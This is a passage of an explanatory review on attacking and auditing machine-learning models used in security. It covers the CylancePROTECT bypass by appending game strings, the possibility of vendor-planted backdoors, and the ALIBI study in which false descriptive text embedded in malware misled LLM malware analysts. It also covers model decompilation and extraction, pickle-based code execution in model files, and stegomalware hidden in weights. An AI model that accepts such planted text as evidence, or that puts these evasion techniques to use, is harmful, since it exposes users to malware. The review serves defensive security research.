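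Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, but do not consider any of the six explanation methods robust against an attacker. Other researchers had already altered inputs to change the explanation without changing the verdict. This is harder to do to a program than to an image because the altered program still has to run.

Later work mostly supports these conclusions. *SoK* (2022) tested explanations on three security applications and also found methods like Integrated Gradients effective, but people had trouble acting on the results. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) criticizes relying on SHAP, a black-box method, alone. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends Warnecke and colleagues' criteria over asking whether an explanation looks plausible. *EGAMA-RC*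 (2026) uses instability as a signal in malware triage, handling a file differently if the explanation of its verdict is unstable.

### Detectors that learn the dataset

Using the explanations, Warnecke and colleagues found that all four systems had learned features that had nothing to do with security but strongly affected the verdicts. The PDF detector, for instance, used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document. Some features were sound, and in one malware family the explanation identified the code that intercepts text messages.

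Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for this problem and nine other common pitfalls in 30 papers from the leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of them the data was at least partly unrepresentative, and in 73% the training used at least some information that a real detector would not have. Accidental features were clearly present in 20%. For some other papers, Arp and colleagues couldn't tell, because nobody had tried to explain the model's decisions.

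Comparing an opaque detector with a simpler one often exposes the problem. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several neural networks, computes 115 features for each network packet. Arp, Quiring and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is outside the normal range. On a recording of a botnet infection, with false alarms held to 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The infection generated so much traffic that volume alone revealed it, so the result is weak evidence of how well either would work on a real network. The same researchers also compared VulDeePecker with a linear support vector machine one-eighteenth its size. With equal false-alarm rates, the smaller model found 96.3% of the vulnerable code samples and VulDeePecker found 81.8%.

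Newer detectors have the same fault. Using a small dataset, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* that networks reading whole program files rely heavily on the empty space compilers leave in a file, at the expense of the code. For intrusion detection on connected devices, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a survey of 91 studies that attributed near-perfect accuracy to unbalanced data and biased evaluation.

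An accidental feature can also be a security hole. If a detector treats a store's web address as a sign that a program is harmless, anyone who knows this can put the address in their malware.

### CylancePROTECT

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product for company computers that used a neural network to judge files, had a vulnerability of this kind in 2019. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, reverse-engineered the product.

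The researchers started with the product's detailed log, which recorded a score for each file from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852 after they changed one byte of it. They then read the program's code, which Cylance had obfuscated, or made deliberately hard to follow. The model was an encrypted file inside one of the program's libraries, and the key was in the program too. They didn't need the key at first, because they could write a small program that passed the encrypted model to the product's own scoring function. It returned −0.852764 for the same file. This let them score any file and follow the calculation step by step.

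The host program turned each file into 7,000 features by checking its properties against lists stored with the model. One list had 3,523 date ranges for the file's time stamp. Three matrix multiplications, each followed by a fixed function, then turned the 7,000 features into 256 numbers, then another 256, and finally a single score. The three matrices contain about 1.9 million weights, which the researchers did not try to interpret.

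They got their lead from a second mechanism that could overrule the network. It compared each file with a few dozen stored reference points, and allowed or blocked any file that was close enough to one of them, whatever its score. Skylight Cyber supposes that Cylance added this list to correct particular mistakes quickly. One entry was named after a popular online game. Copying the game closely enough to match the list looked too difficult, but the researchers guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to accept the game, and that the network might now favour text from it.

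Adding text from the game to their copy of Mimikatz confirmed the guess, raising its score from −852 to 999 without changing what the tool did. In a wider test on 384 malicious files, the best version of the method got 88.5% of them past the model. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, reports a rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests.

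SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight Cyber published the bypass without giving the vendor time to prepare a fix. BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance, replied within days that the bypass was not universal and defeated only one of the product's protections in certain circumstances. It added tampering checks to the code that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, a testing company it had asked to check the fix, tried the researchers' technique and others, and that the new version caught every altered file. In September, Skylight Cyber said that the home edition was still vulnerable to the bypass and that it had been unable to check the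 company edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers to keep other kinds of detection alongside it.

### Accident or plant

The model's numbers did not reveal why it favoured the game, and Skylight Cyber could only speculate. Deliberate training was another possible explanation. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, had already said when BlackBerry announced the purchase in November 2018 that the new owner could train the model to ignore its own state-sponsored malware. Dolan-Gavitt had not tried this on antivirus software but thought it would work. TechCentral.ie's *BlackBerry's Cylance acquisition raises eyebrows in the security community* (2018) reported the remark but found no evidence that Cylance had ever done this, and BlackBerry (2018) denied that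 its products had backdoors.

Skylight Cyber found a network that gives good scores to files containing certain text, and a deliberately planted exception would have looked the same. An accident is much more likely here, but the main evidence for that is the name on the override list, and the weights provide none. To tell an accident from a planted exception, an analyst needs to know which files the vendor trained on, and who added each exemption, when, and in response to what complaint. Even then, a careful insider could disguise a planted exception as a clumsy fix for a false alarm. The vendor needs to close the hole in either case, but whether it was planted affects whether a customer should trust the vendor's next model.

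### Secrecy as a defence

A vendor could argue, with some justification, that opacity protects a detector because attackers can't design malware around rules they can't read. Cylance stored the strings its model looked for only as hashes, so the researchers had to guess which text would work, and they would have found it harder to get started without the detailed log. *EGAMA-RC* cites warnings in surveys that explanations can give attackers new ways to attack.

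But an attacker needs only one weakness, and can often find it without understanding the model. Skylight Cyber found one despite obfuscation and encryption. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) reports that language models can now reverse-engineer the detection logic that leading security products run on customers' machines.

If the vendor moves the model to its own server, attackers no longer have a copy, but they can still see its answers. Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks on the answers of an Android malware detector and a PDF malware detector, then compared explanations of the substitutes with explanations of the originals. About seven of the ten most important features matched for the Android detector, and between five and six for the PDF detector. The experiment assumed unlimited queries, so limiting queries would slow an attacker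 down.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues advise designers to assume, where possible, that the attacker has white-box access. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This evidence suggests that secrecy delays attacks on a detector. Secrecy also left customers with no practical way to see that their antivirus program favoured a game, though a few determined outsiders found out.

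### Language models as malware analysts

Some security teams now use large language models to supply the reasons that opaque detectors don't give. The model reads facts extracted from a file and writes an assessment in ordinary prose. Microsoft and VirusTotal both offer such tools. *Malaika* (2026) concludes that reliable results depend on both the model's ability and tying its reasoning to evidence. That evidence is hard to rely on because much of it comes from the person who wrote the malicious file.

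In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malicious programs that falsely but coherently described them as legitimate software. The text never ran, and the programs behaved as before. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly flagged 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs, but it called 30 of those 35 harmless once the text was added. Embedded commands to ignore the evidence changed none of its verdicts, so its resistance to commands did not protect it against a plausible false explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but they gave lower severity ratings and less confident answers even when their verdicts stayed correct.

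The attacker needed no access to the model or its instructions, and had to submit each file only once. Choi and colleagues also told the model to verify what it read. This roughly halved the number of malicious programs it classified as harmless, but it still misclassified 42.9% of them. The added text wouldn't deceive an analyst who runs the program and watches it, but tools like this are often used to choose which files analysts run.

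In both this case and the CylancePROTECT case, text that the program never uses changed the verdict. With a language model, such text also changes the explanation, so the analyst receives a fluent but mistaken argument for releasing the file, which may be harder to doubt than a score alone. Choi and colleagues recommend that such tools separate verified facts from claims the attacker could have written.

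## Finding the model in a program and recovering it

To test a model thoroughly, an analyst has to find it in the program and extract it in a form that runs on its own. How hard this is depends on how the developer shipped it. Many models are separate files in a known format. Others exist only as machine code, because the developer used a deep-learning compiler, which turns a network into a program. Some developers also encrypt the model or run it in protected hardware.

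### Models in separate files

A model is easiest to find and recover when it is stored in a published format such as ONNX, which many machine-learning tools can read, or TensorFlow Lite, which is common on phones. An analyst can search the installed program for files in these formats and for the libraries that read them. If there is a library but no model, the program may download the model later or keep it in a database, as Rspamd does. Opening a file in some formats can run code, so it is safer to open unknown files on an isolated machine.

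To recover a model from a device, the analyst first needs the firmware. The security firm HiddenLayer worked through the firmware and programs of a Wyze home camera to reach the model that detects people. In *DnD*, Wu, Kim and colleagues (2022) connected a debugger to a microcontroller board and copied the program out of its memory.

A model file made for a phone often lacks what a tester needs, because its format is designed only for running the model. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* (2024) presents REOM, a tool that converts TensorFlow Lite models to ONNX, removes the parts that interfere with testing, and converts the result to a format that supports white-box methods. REOM automatically converted 92.6% of 244 models.

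### How a neural-network decompiler works

A neural network is a series of standard operations, called operators, such as ReLU. When the model is a separate file, a general inference engine reads the list of operators and runs them. A deep-learning compiler such as Apache's TVM or Facebook's Glow instead writes machine code for each operator in the network and leaves the weights as unlabelled blocks of numbers. An ordinary decompiler, which turns machine code into something like C, would show the analyst long nested loops of arithmetic without identifying the layers.

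Three research tools go further and rebuild the network itself: DnD, BTD (*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and the newer NeuroDeX (*NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). All three follow roughly the same steps.

DnD, BTD and NeuroDeX begin by finding the operators, which is possible because the compiler usually gives each one its own function. DnD looks for candidate functions that contain nested loops or call mathematical library routines. It identifies the function that calls the most candidates as the inference function, which runs the whole network, and discards any candidates that the inference function doesn't call. BTD and NeuroDeX get their lists of functions from general reverse-engineering programs.

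The tool then has to identify each operator. A convolution, for example, slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over its input and adds up the products at each position. For a 3×3 input and a 2×2 filter, DnD recovers this formula from the machine code:

output[*i*][*j*] = sum over *u* and *v* of input[*i*+*u*][*j*+*v*] × filter[*u*][*v*]

DnD uses symbolic execution to describe the arithmetic inside each operator, with the loop counters as the unknowns. It goes through each loop only once, since every pass does the same arithmetic at different addresses. Describing one operator this way is much easier than using symbolic execution to solve backwards from a model's score.

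DnD compares the formula with templates made by compiling known operators. Convolutions and fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, both compute sums of products, but a convolution's code has at least four loop counters and a fully connected layer's has two. BTD uses a small neural network trained to recognise operators from their machine instructions. NeuroDeX uses the sizes of an operator's inputs and outputs to rule out most types where it can, then gives the decompiled code to a large language model, which picks from the remaining types.

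The next step is to recover the dimensions. Liu, Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the program reads four input numbers to compute one output number, at offsets of 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the first two are neighbours and the filter is two numbers wide. The third is 12 bytes, or three numbers, after the first, so each row of the input has three numbers. The stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step, follows from this formula:

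output size = ⌊(input size + 2 × padding − filter size) / stride⌋ + 1

Padding is a border of zeros around the input, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the input size is 3, the filter size is 2, there is no padding and the output size is 2, the stride is 1.

The tool rebuilds the network's graph by checking which operator writes to the memory that another operator reads. BTD and NeuroDeX do this by running the program once and recording the addresses. One meaningless input in the right format is enough, because the network runs nearly the same instructions for any input.

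Finally, the tool copies the weights from memory and restores their original order, which compilers often change so that the processor can handle several weights at once. For example, a layer with 64 filters may be stored as eight groups of eight. The tool then writes out the network in a standard format, and the analyst can compare the recovered network's outputs with those of the original program.

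### How well recovery works

| Tool | Compilers | Processors | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | Glow, TVM | Arm Thumb, AArch64, x86-64 | 15 programs from 3 networks | All 15 had the right structure and gave the same labels as the originals |
| BTD | TVM, Glow, NNFusion | x86-64 | 65 programs from 8 networks | 59 correct |
| NeuroDeX | TVM, Glow | x86-64, AArch64 | 96 programs from 12 networks | 88 ordinary programs matched after corrections; 8 quantised ones gave the same label 72% of the time on average |

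DnD could handle 59 of the 70 operators that Wu, Kim and colleagues collected from 37 widely used networks. The other 11 included operators that sort or search, and recurrent ones, which feed their output back in as input. Li and colleagues say that DnD's symbolic execution is too slow for large networks and that it handles compiler optimisations poorly. Wu, Kim and colleagues did show that DnD can separate a convolution from a ReLU that the compiler has merged into it, but they tested only three networks.

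All six of BTD's failures were on versions of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, compiled with TVM. In some, TVM had added a step that rearranged the input, which caused BTD's rules for finding dimensions to fail. In others, one layer's weights were in an order that BTD did not handle correctly, so it recovered about 73,000 of them incorrectly. Liu, Yuan and colleagues say that experienced users can quickly fix three of the six.

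Li and colleagues also found overlap between the training and test data for BTD's operator recogniser. About 58% of the training data for TVM, and 18% for Glow, appeared in the test data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found this kind of pitfall in many security papers. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap and retrained the recogniser, it identified between 55% and 80% of operators correctly on average, depending on the compiler version. They were testing a rival to their own tool, but the overlap is a serious flaw. It affects only operator recognition, because BTD recovered all the models accurately once they had corrected the operator types.

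NeuroDeX identified 99.2% of the operators in TVM programs and 97.6% in Glow programs. It sometimes mistook averaging for summing, and once read a filter size of 13 as 17. About half of its errors in identifying operators require a person to check the decompiled code. Li and colleagues say that NeuroDeX does not depend on a particular language model, but in their tests on Glow programs, GPT-4o mini identified only 31% to 37% of operators, while GPT-4.1 identified 98% to 100%. Current models would probably make few errors at this step.

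Quantised models are harder to recover. Quantisation stores weights as low-precision numbers, here integers, and the factors for converting them back can get mixed up with other multiplications in the compiled code. NeuroDeX estimates the missing factors by running 5,000 images through the original program and training only those factors to match its outputs. The worst of the eight recovered models agreed with the original on only 26.4% of images. Even a copy with 72% agreement is a poor basis for a security test, since it might lack an exception planted in the original.

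A match on every test input doesn't guarantee an exact copy either. Liu, Yuan and colleagues compared image models on 100 images each, and a hundred random files would usually miss the exception in the toy network above. Such a test could also miss an error in a part of the network that rarely affects the output. Analysts can reduce this risk by comparing the values inside the network after each operator, as NeuroDeX does to correct some of its errors.

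### Newer tools

The three decompilers work only on programs compiled for an ordinary processor. Many devices instead use a general engine that reads the model from a proprietary file, and some run the model on an accelerator, a chip designed for neural networks. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) handles both cases by analyzing data instead of code. It records each operator's inputs and outputs and uses a trained model to infer the operator's type and settings from them.

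An analyst cannot see the individual operators running inside an accelerator. NeuroScope therefore removes the library that controls the accelerator, or edits a configuration file, so that the engine falls back to the main processor. In tests on two boards, it recovered the exact structure in 92% to 100% of trials, depending on the network. It does not recover the weights, supports only 12 types of operator, and fails if the manufacturer has disabled debugging or if the engine has no fallback, as with Nvidia's TensorRT on its Jetson boards.

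Reverse engineering of ordinary programs is also moving towards language-model agents. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes agents that work mainly from decompiled code, much as NeuroDeX does when it identifies operators. Such agents could plausibly make some of the corrections that these tools still leave to people.

Decompilers have trouble with the more complicated structures of large language models. But Li and colleagues know of no mature way to compile such models into standalone programs. The models' weights usually ship as separate files, which an analyst can read without a decompiler.

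### Random forests and support vector machines

These decompilers are for neural networks, but an analyst can recover the other two kinds of model with ordinary tools. If a compiler has turned a random forest into nested comparisons, a general decompiler shows them almost unchanged. The analyst mainly has to write a script that collects thousands of thresholds, feature positions and leaf values. Some compilers convert the thresholds to integers for speed, and the analyst then also has to find the conversion rule.

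If the forest is stored as arrays, the analyst can tell from the loop that reads them which numbers are feature positions, thresholds and links to the next comparison, and then extract every tree.

For a kernel support vector machine, the analyst needs to find the table of support vectors and the list of coefficients. With the Gaussian kernel, the code subtracts a stored row from the input, squares and adds the differences, and calls an exponential function, so a loop around such a call is a good place to start looking. Dividing the number of values in the table by the number of features gives the number of support vectors. The analyst can check the coefficients by adding them up. Standard training makes the coefficients of malicious and harmless support vectors cancel out, so the sum should be about zero if the stored values include their signs.

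### Encryption, obfuscation and secure hardware

Many developers do not protect their models, despite good commercial reasons to do so. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Sun and others, which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning left their models unprotected. Sun's team could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did protect them. These figures suggest that models could be extracted from about four-fifths of such apps. Li and colleagues also cite DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps and runs them using the app's own code, which worked for 82.73% of the models. Skylight Cyber had done much the same by hand when it passed Cylance's encrypted model to the product's own scoring function.

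Encryption alone is weak protection, so a developer may also obfuscate the machine code, but general-purpose obfuscators do little to protect neural networks. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, tried four of them on six networks and still recovered 98.5% of the operators. These tools mostly disguise integer arithmetic and branches, but a network consists mainly of floating-point arithmetic and has few branches.

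Zhong and colleagues then built NeuroShield, an obfuscator specifically for neural networks. It merges operators in unusual ways, inserts fake ones and reorders the calculations. This cut the share of operators that their attack recovered to 3.03% for image models and 47.18% for language models, and the programs took 7.8% to 36.1% longer to run. A new attack might recover more. The team has published the code, so someone hiding a malicious model could use it too.

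Secure hardware is the hardest obstacle. Some processors have an isolated area that other software cannot read, even software that fully controls the operating system. If the model is decrypted and run only there, copying the computer's memory does not reveal it. An analyst with the device can try to infer the model from physical side channels, such as the device's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) review this work in a survey of neural-network extraction. Liu, Yuan and colleagues note that side-channel methods mostly recover a network's structure and only sometimes its other details. If the analyst cannot recover the model this way, the remaining options are to use black-box access or ask the vendor for the model.

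### What the analyst has afterwards

These tools are just as useful for stealing or attacking a model, and much of the research measures success that way. Wu, Kim and colleagues used the model they recovered from a microcontroller to make tiny changes to images to cause wrong answers. The changes cut the original model's accuracy from 88.4% to 11.4%, while an attack without the recovered model cut it only to 57.3%. An analyst can use the same access to look for weaknesses before an attacker does, or to repair a model its developer no longer supports.

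Recovering the model gives the analyst white-box access and a copy they can test millions of times without the original program. The copy still needs the right input, so for the mail gateway the analyst also has to recover the feature-extraction code.

An analyst who has recovered a model still does not know how it behaves. MobileNet v2, one of the networks that Wu, Kim and colleagues decompiled, has 105 operators and about 3.4 million weights, and even with a perfect copy the analyst would still have to find the inputs that make it do something unexpected.

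## Malicious code and payloads carried in a model file

Before testing what a model does, an analyst has to check whether the file itself is dangerous. A file containing an accurate spam filter can still harm the computer that loads it. Some model files contain code that runs when a program loads or uses the model. Others carry the bytes of a malicious program among the weights, where they do nothing until separate code extracts and runs them.

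### How loading a model can run code

During deserialization, a program rebuilds the model's layers and weight arrays as objects in memory. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based formats, which store values in a fixed layout, from code-based formats, which store instructions for rebuilding the objects. SafeTensors and GGUF are data-based. Pickle, Python's general-purpose serialization format, is code-based, and the machine-learning framework PyTorch uses it inside its model files.

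A pickle file is in effect a small program that Python runs on a simple built-in interpreter. Most of its instructions assemble numbers and lists. Others import a function or class, call it with arguments stored in the file, or alter an object that already exists. Ordinary models need these instructions because many of their parts are instances of library classes. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file may import. An attacker can import a function that runs operating system commands and call it with any command, which then runs with the permissions of the program loading the model.

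The SafeTensors format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. The loader reads the name, shape and values of each block of weights and copies them into memory. The program that reads a data-based file can still have flaws, and so can the code around it. *MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 vulnerability in llama_cpp_python, a library for running language models, that affected more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

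An attacker can also misuse a framework's legitimate operations. The TensorFlow framework saves a model as a graph of operations, which can include ones that read files or communicate over a network. In 2025 Zhu and others published four attacks that combine such operations to leak files, expose the computer's network address, run code or open a remote command line. Some scanners flag a few of these operations, but they also flag harmless models that contain them.

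Pickle is still common even though safer formats exist. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found that 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle-based model files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of these had 7.2 million downloads a month, so refusing every pickle file would be impractical for many users.

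### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

The usual defence is a static scanner that reads the pickle instructions and checks the imported functions against a list. ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a denylist with a list of safe functions.

Denylists always have gaps, since Python and its libraries contain many functions that can run a command indirectly. They also produce false alarms, because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. YOLO models, which detect objects in images, often use Python's getattr function to look up part of a layer while loading. Scanners flag getattr because an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, and found no malicious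 behaviour in any of them.

An allowlist permits only functions known to be safe. The scanner Fickling uses one, and PyTorch has a restricted loader that refuses anything outside its list. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a more flexible loader, which analyses a machine-learning library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, and permits only those at load time. It blocked all 84 malicious models in its test set, but failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones, about 20%. YOLO models accounted for 36 of those failures.

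A scanner also has to find the pickle instructions, which may be inside compressed or nested archives. If it unpacks a file differently from the framework, it can miss instructions that the framework will run. Qin and colleagues tried ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven published examples that exploit this mismatch, and none could scan any of them. They also found a gap in how scanners handle a lookup table that Python uses to abbreviate function names. A file can change the table and then import a dangerous function by its abbreviation instead of its name. ModelScan didn't flag either of their two test files, and PickleScan flagged them only because it didn't recognise the module that holds the table.

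DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, lets the framework unpack the file and takes over before the pickle instructions run. It imitates the interpreter but replaces each sensitive step with a symbol, recording which function the file would have called and with what arguments. A language model then classifies whether the relevant part of that record looks like normal loading. On 1,051 files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest, taking an average of 4.2 seconds per file. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could scan.

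DITTO's results depend on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, all demonstrations that ran a harmless command. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The record also contains text that the attacker wrote, and earlier experiments by Choi and colleagues showed how such text can mislead a language model. Qin and colleagues report that DITTO resisted this kind of attack in one preliminary test, but acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

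### Watching what a model does

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in a separate process and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Disguising the instructions in the file doesn't help an attacker, because most harmful actions need system calls.

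It is hard to tell which calls the model caused. Loading one PyTorch model can produce thousands of calls, nearly all from the framework and its libraries. Ali and Case cite an earlier system that monitored models as they loaded and relied on manual review of suspicious calls, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

ModelShield solves this by labelling the calls. It wraps the framework's loading and inference functions, and when one of them starts, the wrapper records an identifier and the current phase (loading or inference) for the thread running it. A thread is a single line of execution within a program. At each system call, a small probe in the core of the Linux operating system looks up the thread and attaches its identifier to the call. New threads and processes inherit the identifier from the thread that started them, so ModelShield can trace a command back through several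 processes to the model that triggered it.

ModelShield then compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns in eight classes, including ransomware, data theft and remote control. A pattern usually needs several connected steps. For example, ModelShield reports theft only if the process reads a file of login keys, connects to an outside address and sends a plausible amount of data over the same connection. To catch code that runs only during inference, it generates an input of the right type, such as a random image, and runs the model on it.

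Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on the test set from *PickleBall*:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library, enforced at loading | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Static scanner | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Static scanner | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 | 16 |
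| Fickling | Static scanner | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Classifier trained on system calls | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Labelled system calls | 47 | 0 |

The figure for Fickling is doubtful. Qin and colleagues took most of their malicious files from the same collection and found that Fickling missed only 1.2% of those it could scan. Both teams agree that it flags nearly every harmless model, so at its default settings it is of little use on its own. Each team was also comparing its own tool with rival tools.

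ModelShield caught just over half of the malicious models, but many of the 37 it missed did no harm. Twenty-three of them ran without doing anything that matches an attack, and most of these only printed a message. Another nine needed missing software or Windows, four were broken or incomplete, and one contained no payload. After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, the number caught rose from 47 to 52. An analyst would still want to know about a model that runs hidden code to print a message, since its author could add something worse in the next version. Static scanners are better at finding such files.

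Runtime observation was much better than static scanning at detecting disguised attacks. Ali and Case tested 29 published ways of evading scanners: 15 that swap a forbidden function for an equivalent one, 10 that use unusual packaging, and the four TensorFlow attacks. ModelShield detected all 29. The best static scanner in this test, ModelAudit, detected 14 of the substitutions and five of the packaging tricks. It also flagged the TensorFlow attacks, but Ali and Case didn't count these detections because it gave the same warnings for harmless models.

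### What scans of public models have found

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. The malicious code ran during loading in 22 of them and during inference in 19, so a tool that monitors only loading would have missed nearly half.

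One of the 41 was labeled as a version of the Qwen2 language model, which should have had about 300 MB of weights, but its model file was only 10.2 kB. Loading it gave someone on the internet a command line on the user's computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had detected it. An analyst could have caught it by comparing the file's size with the expected size of the weights.

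Of the same 41 models, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These percentages don't measure what ModelShield missed, because the 41 were selected using ModelShield. Ali and Case therefore ran the static scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

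ModelShield scans a model in a median of 12.3 seconds, and 90% of scans finish within 35.5 seconds, so one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. By 19 August 2026 it had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more malicious ones.

An earlier survey, *Models Are Codes* (2024), reports that its static analysis tool, MalHug, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 and nine malicious data-loading scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some stole passwords or other credentials, and others gave an attacker remote control. The rate per model is lower than ModelShield's, but the methods and periods differ too much for this to show that attacks have become more common.

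ModelShield's main weakness is that it misses code that doesn't run during the test. An author can make the code wait for a particular date, computer or input, and a made-up image is unlikely to trigger it. A static scanner can still detect such code if it is in the file undisguised. Ali and Case recommend using both methods. The eight confirmed cases support this, since either method alone would have missed some of the malicious models in the wider scan or hidden them among false alarms.

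### Why weights can hold other data

In the second kind of malicious file, an attacker has taken an ordinary set of weights and replaced part of each number with part of another file. Hiding data inside other data is called steganography, and malware hidden this way is called stegomalware.

Frameworks have traditionally stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, the next eight give the exponent, which sets the rough size, and the last 23 give the digits:

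value = ± 1.*m* × 2<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *m* stands for the digits and *n* for the exponent. *EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a weight of about −0.01176. Whatever values its last 16 bits take, the weight stays between −0.01172 and −0.01178, a change of less than 0.4%. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of weighted inputs, so small errors tend to cancel out, and the network's answers hardly change. Changing the last 24 bits can move the weight anywhere between about −0.008 and −0.031. Large networks often tolerate that as well, because many of their weights are redundant.

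StegoNet (2020) could hide a payload of up to about 15% of a model's size without loss of accuracy. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB copy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. This required retraining the rest of the network afterwards; without retraining, the limit was 26.8 MB. The network only had to sort small pictures of clothing into ten categories. AlexNet is far larger than necessary for that task, so the result probably overstates what a model of a more suitable size could hold.

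*EvilModel 2.0* extended the tests to ten standard networks and 19 malware samples. Replacing half of each number allowed payloads of up to 48.52% of the model's size with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Replacing three-quarters of each number was riskier, and one of the larger samples cut the accuracy of MobileNet, a small network, from 71.9% to 0.1%.

These payloads are fragile because changing the weights corrupts the hidden file. MaleficNet addresses this by spreading each bit of the payload over many weights and adding error-correcting codes, which radio systems use to recover messages from noisy signals. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* reports little or no loss of performance and says that malware detectors and statistical tests missed the payload. When Tan and colleagues applied the method to four open language models, the payload survived, but their measure of remaining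 performance fell below 1% for the unmodified models. Their test was much harsher than hiding one small file, because they embedded 12 malware samples repeatedly throughout each model.

Tan and colleagues' own method, MEASER, hides payloads in language models and is designed to survive the changes users commonly make to a model after downloading it. It picks the weights that can be altered with the least damage, changes them enough to outlast rounding, and adds error correction. The team recovered every bit of the payload after rounding the weights to eight or four bits and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). Their performance measure stayed above 97%.

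*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) describes a way to hide data in a model by reordering the neurons within its layers, without changing the value of any weight. The order doesn't affect what the network computes, provided that the connections to the next layer are reordered to match. Three neurons have six possible orders, enough to encode two bits, and *n* neurons can encode about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) bits. Mistral 7B, a mid-sized language model, can hold about 714 kB this way. Wood and Stringer used all of that capacity to hide an image file and recovered the image exactly. The model's answers changed slightly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added.

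### The code that extracts the payload

The inference engine treats bytes hidden in a model's weights as parts of ordinary numbers, which it multiplies by its inputs. It never runs them as instructions. The hidden file can do harm only if other code reads the weights, reassembles the file and starts it.

Dark Reading reported in December 2022 that HiddenLayer researchers had stored a working copy of the Quantum ransomware in the low-order bits of a PyTorch model's weights and added a short script to the model file. When a user loaded the model, pickle ran the script, which rebuilt the ransomware in memory and launched it. The antivirus software of the time gave no warning. The attack still depended on the pickle weakness that lets a model with no hidden bytes run malicious code. A SafeTensors file with identical weights would have done nothing by itself.

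An analyst should therefore put most of the effort into finding the extraction code. If the model is in a code-based format, the code may be in the model file. Otherwise it has to be in the host program, a library the program uses, or another file that comes with the model. Ordinary inference rarely needs to convert weights into raw bytes, write them to an executable file, or mark them as executable in memory. Wood and Stringer warn that the first part of the extraction can look harmless because it uses the same array operations as ordinary machine-learning programs. They also note that real attacks so far have typically kept the payload in code or data outside the weights.

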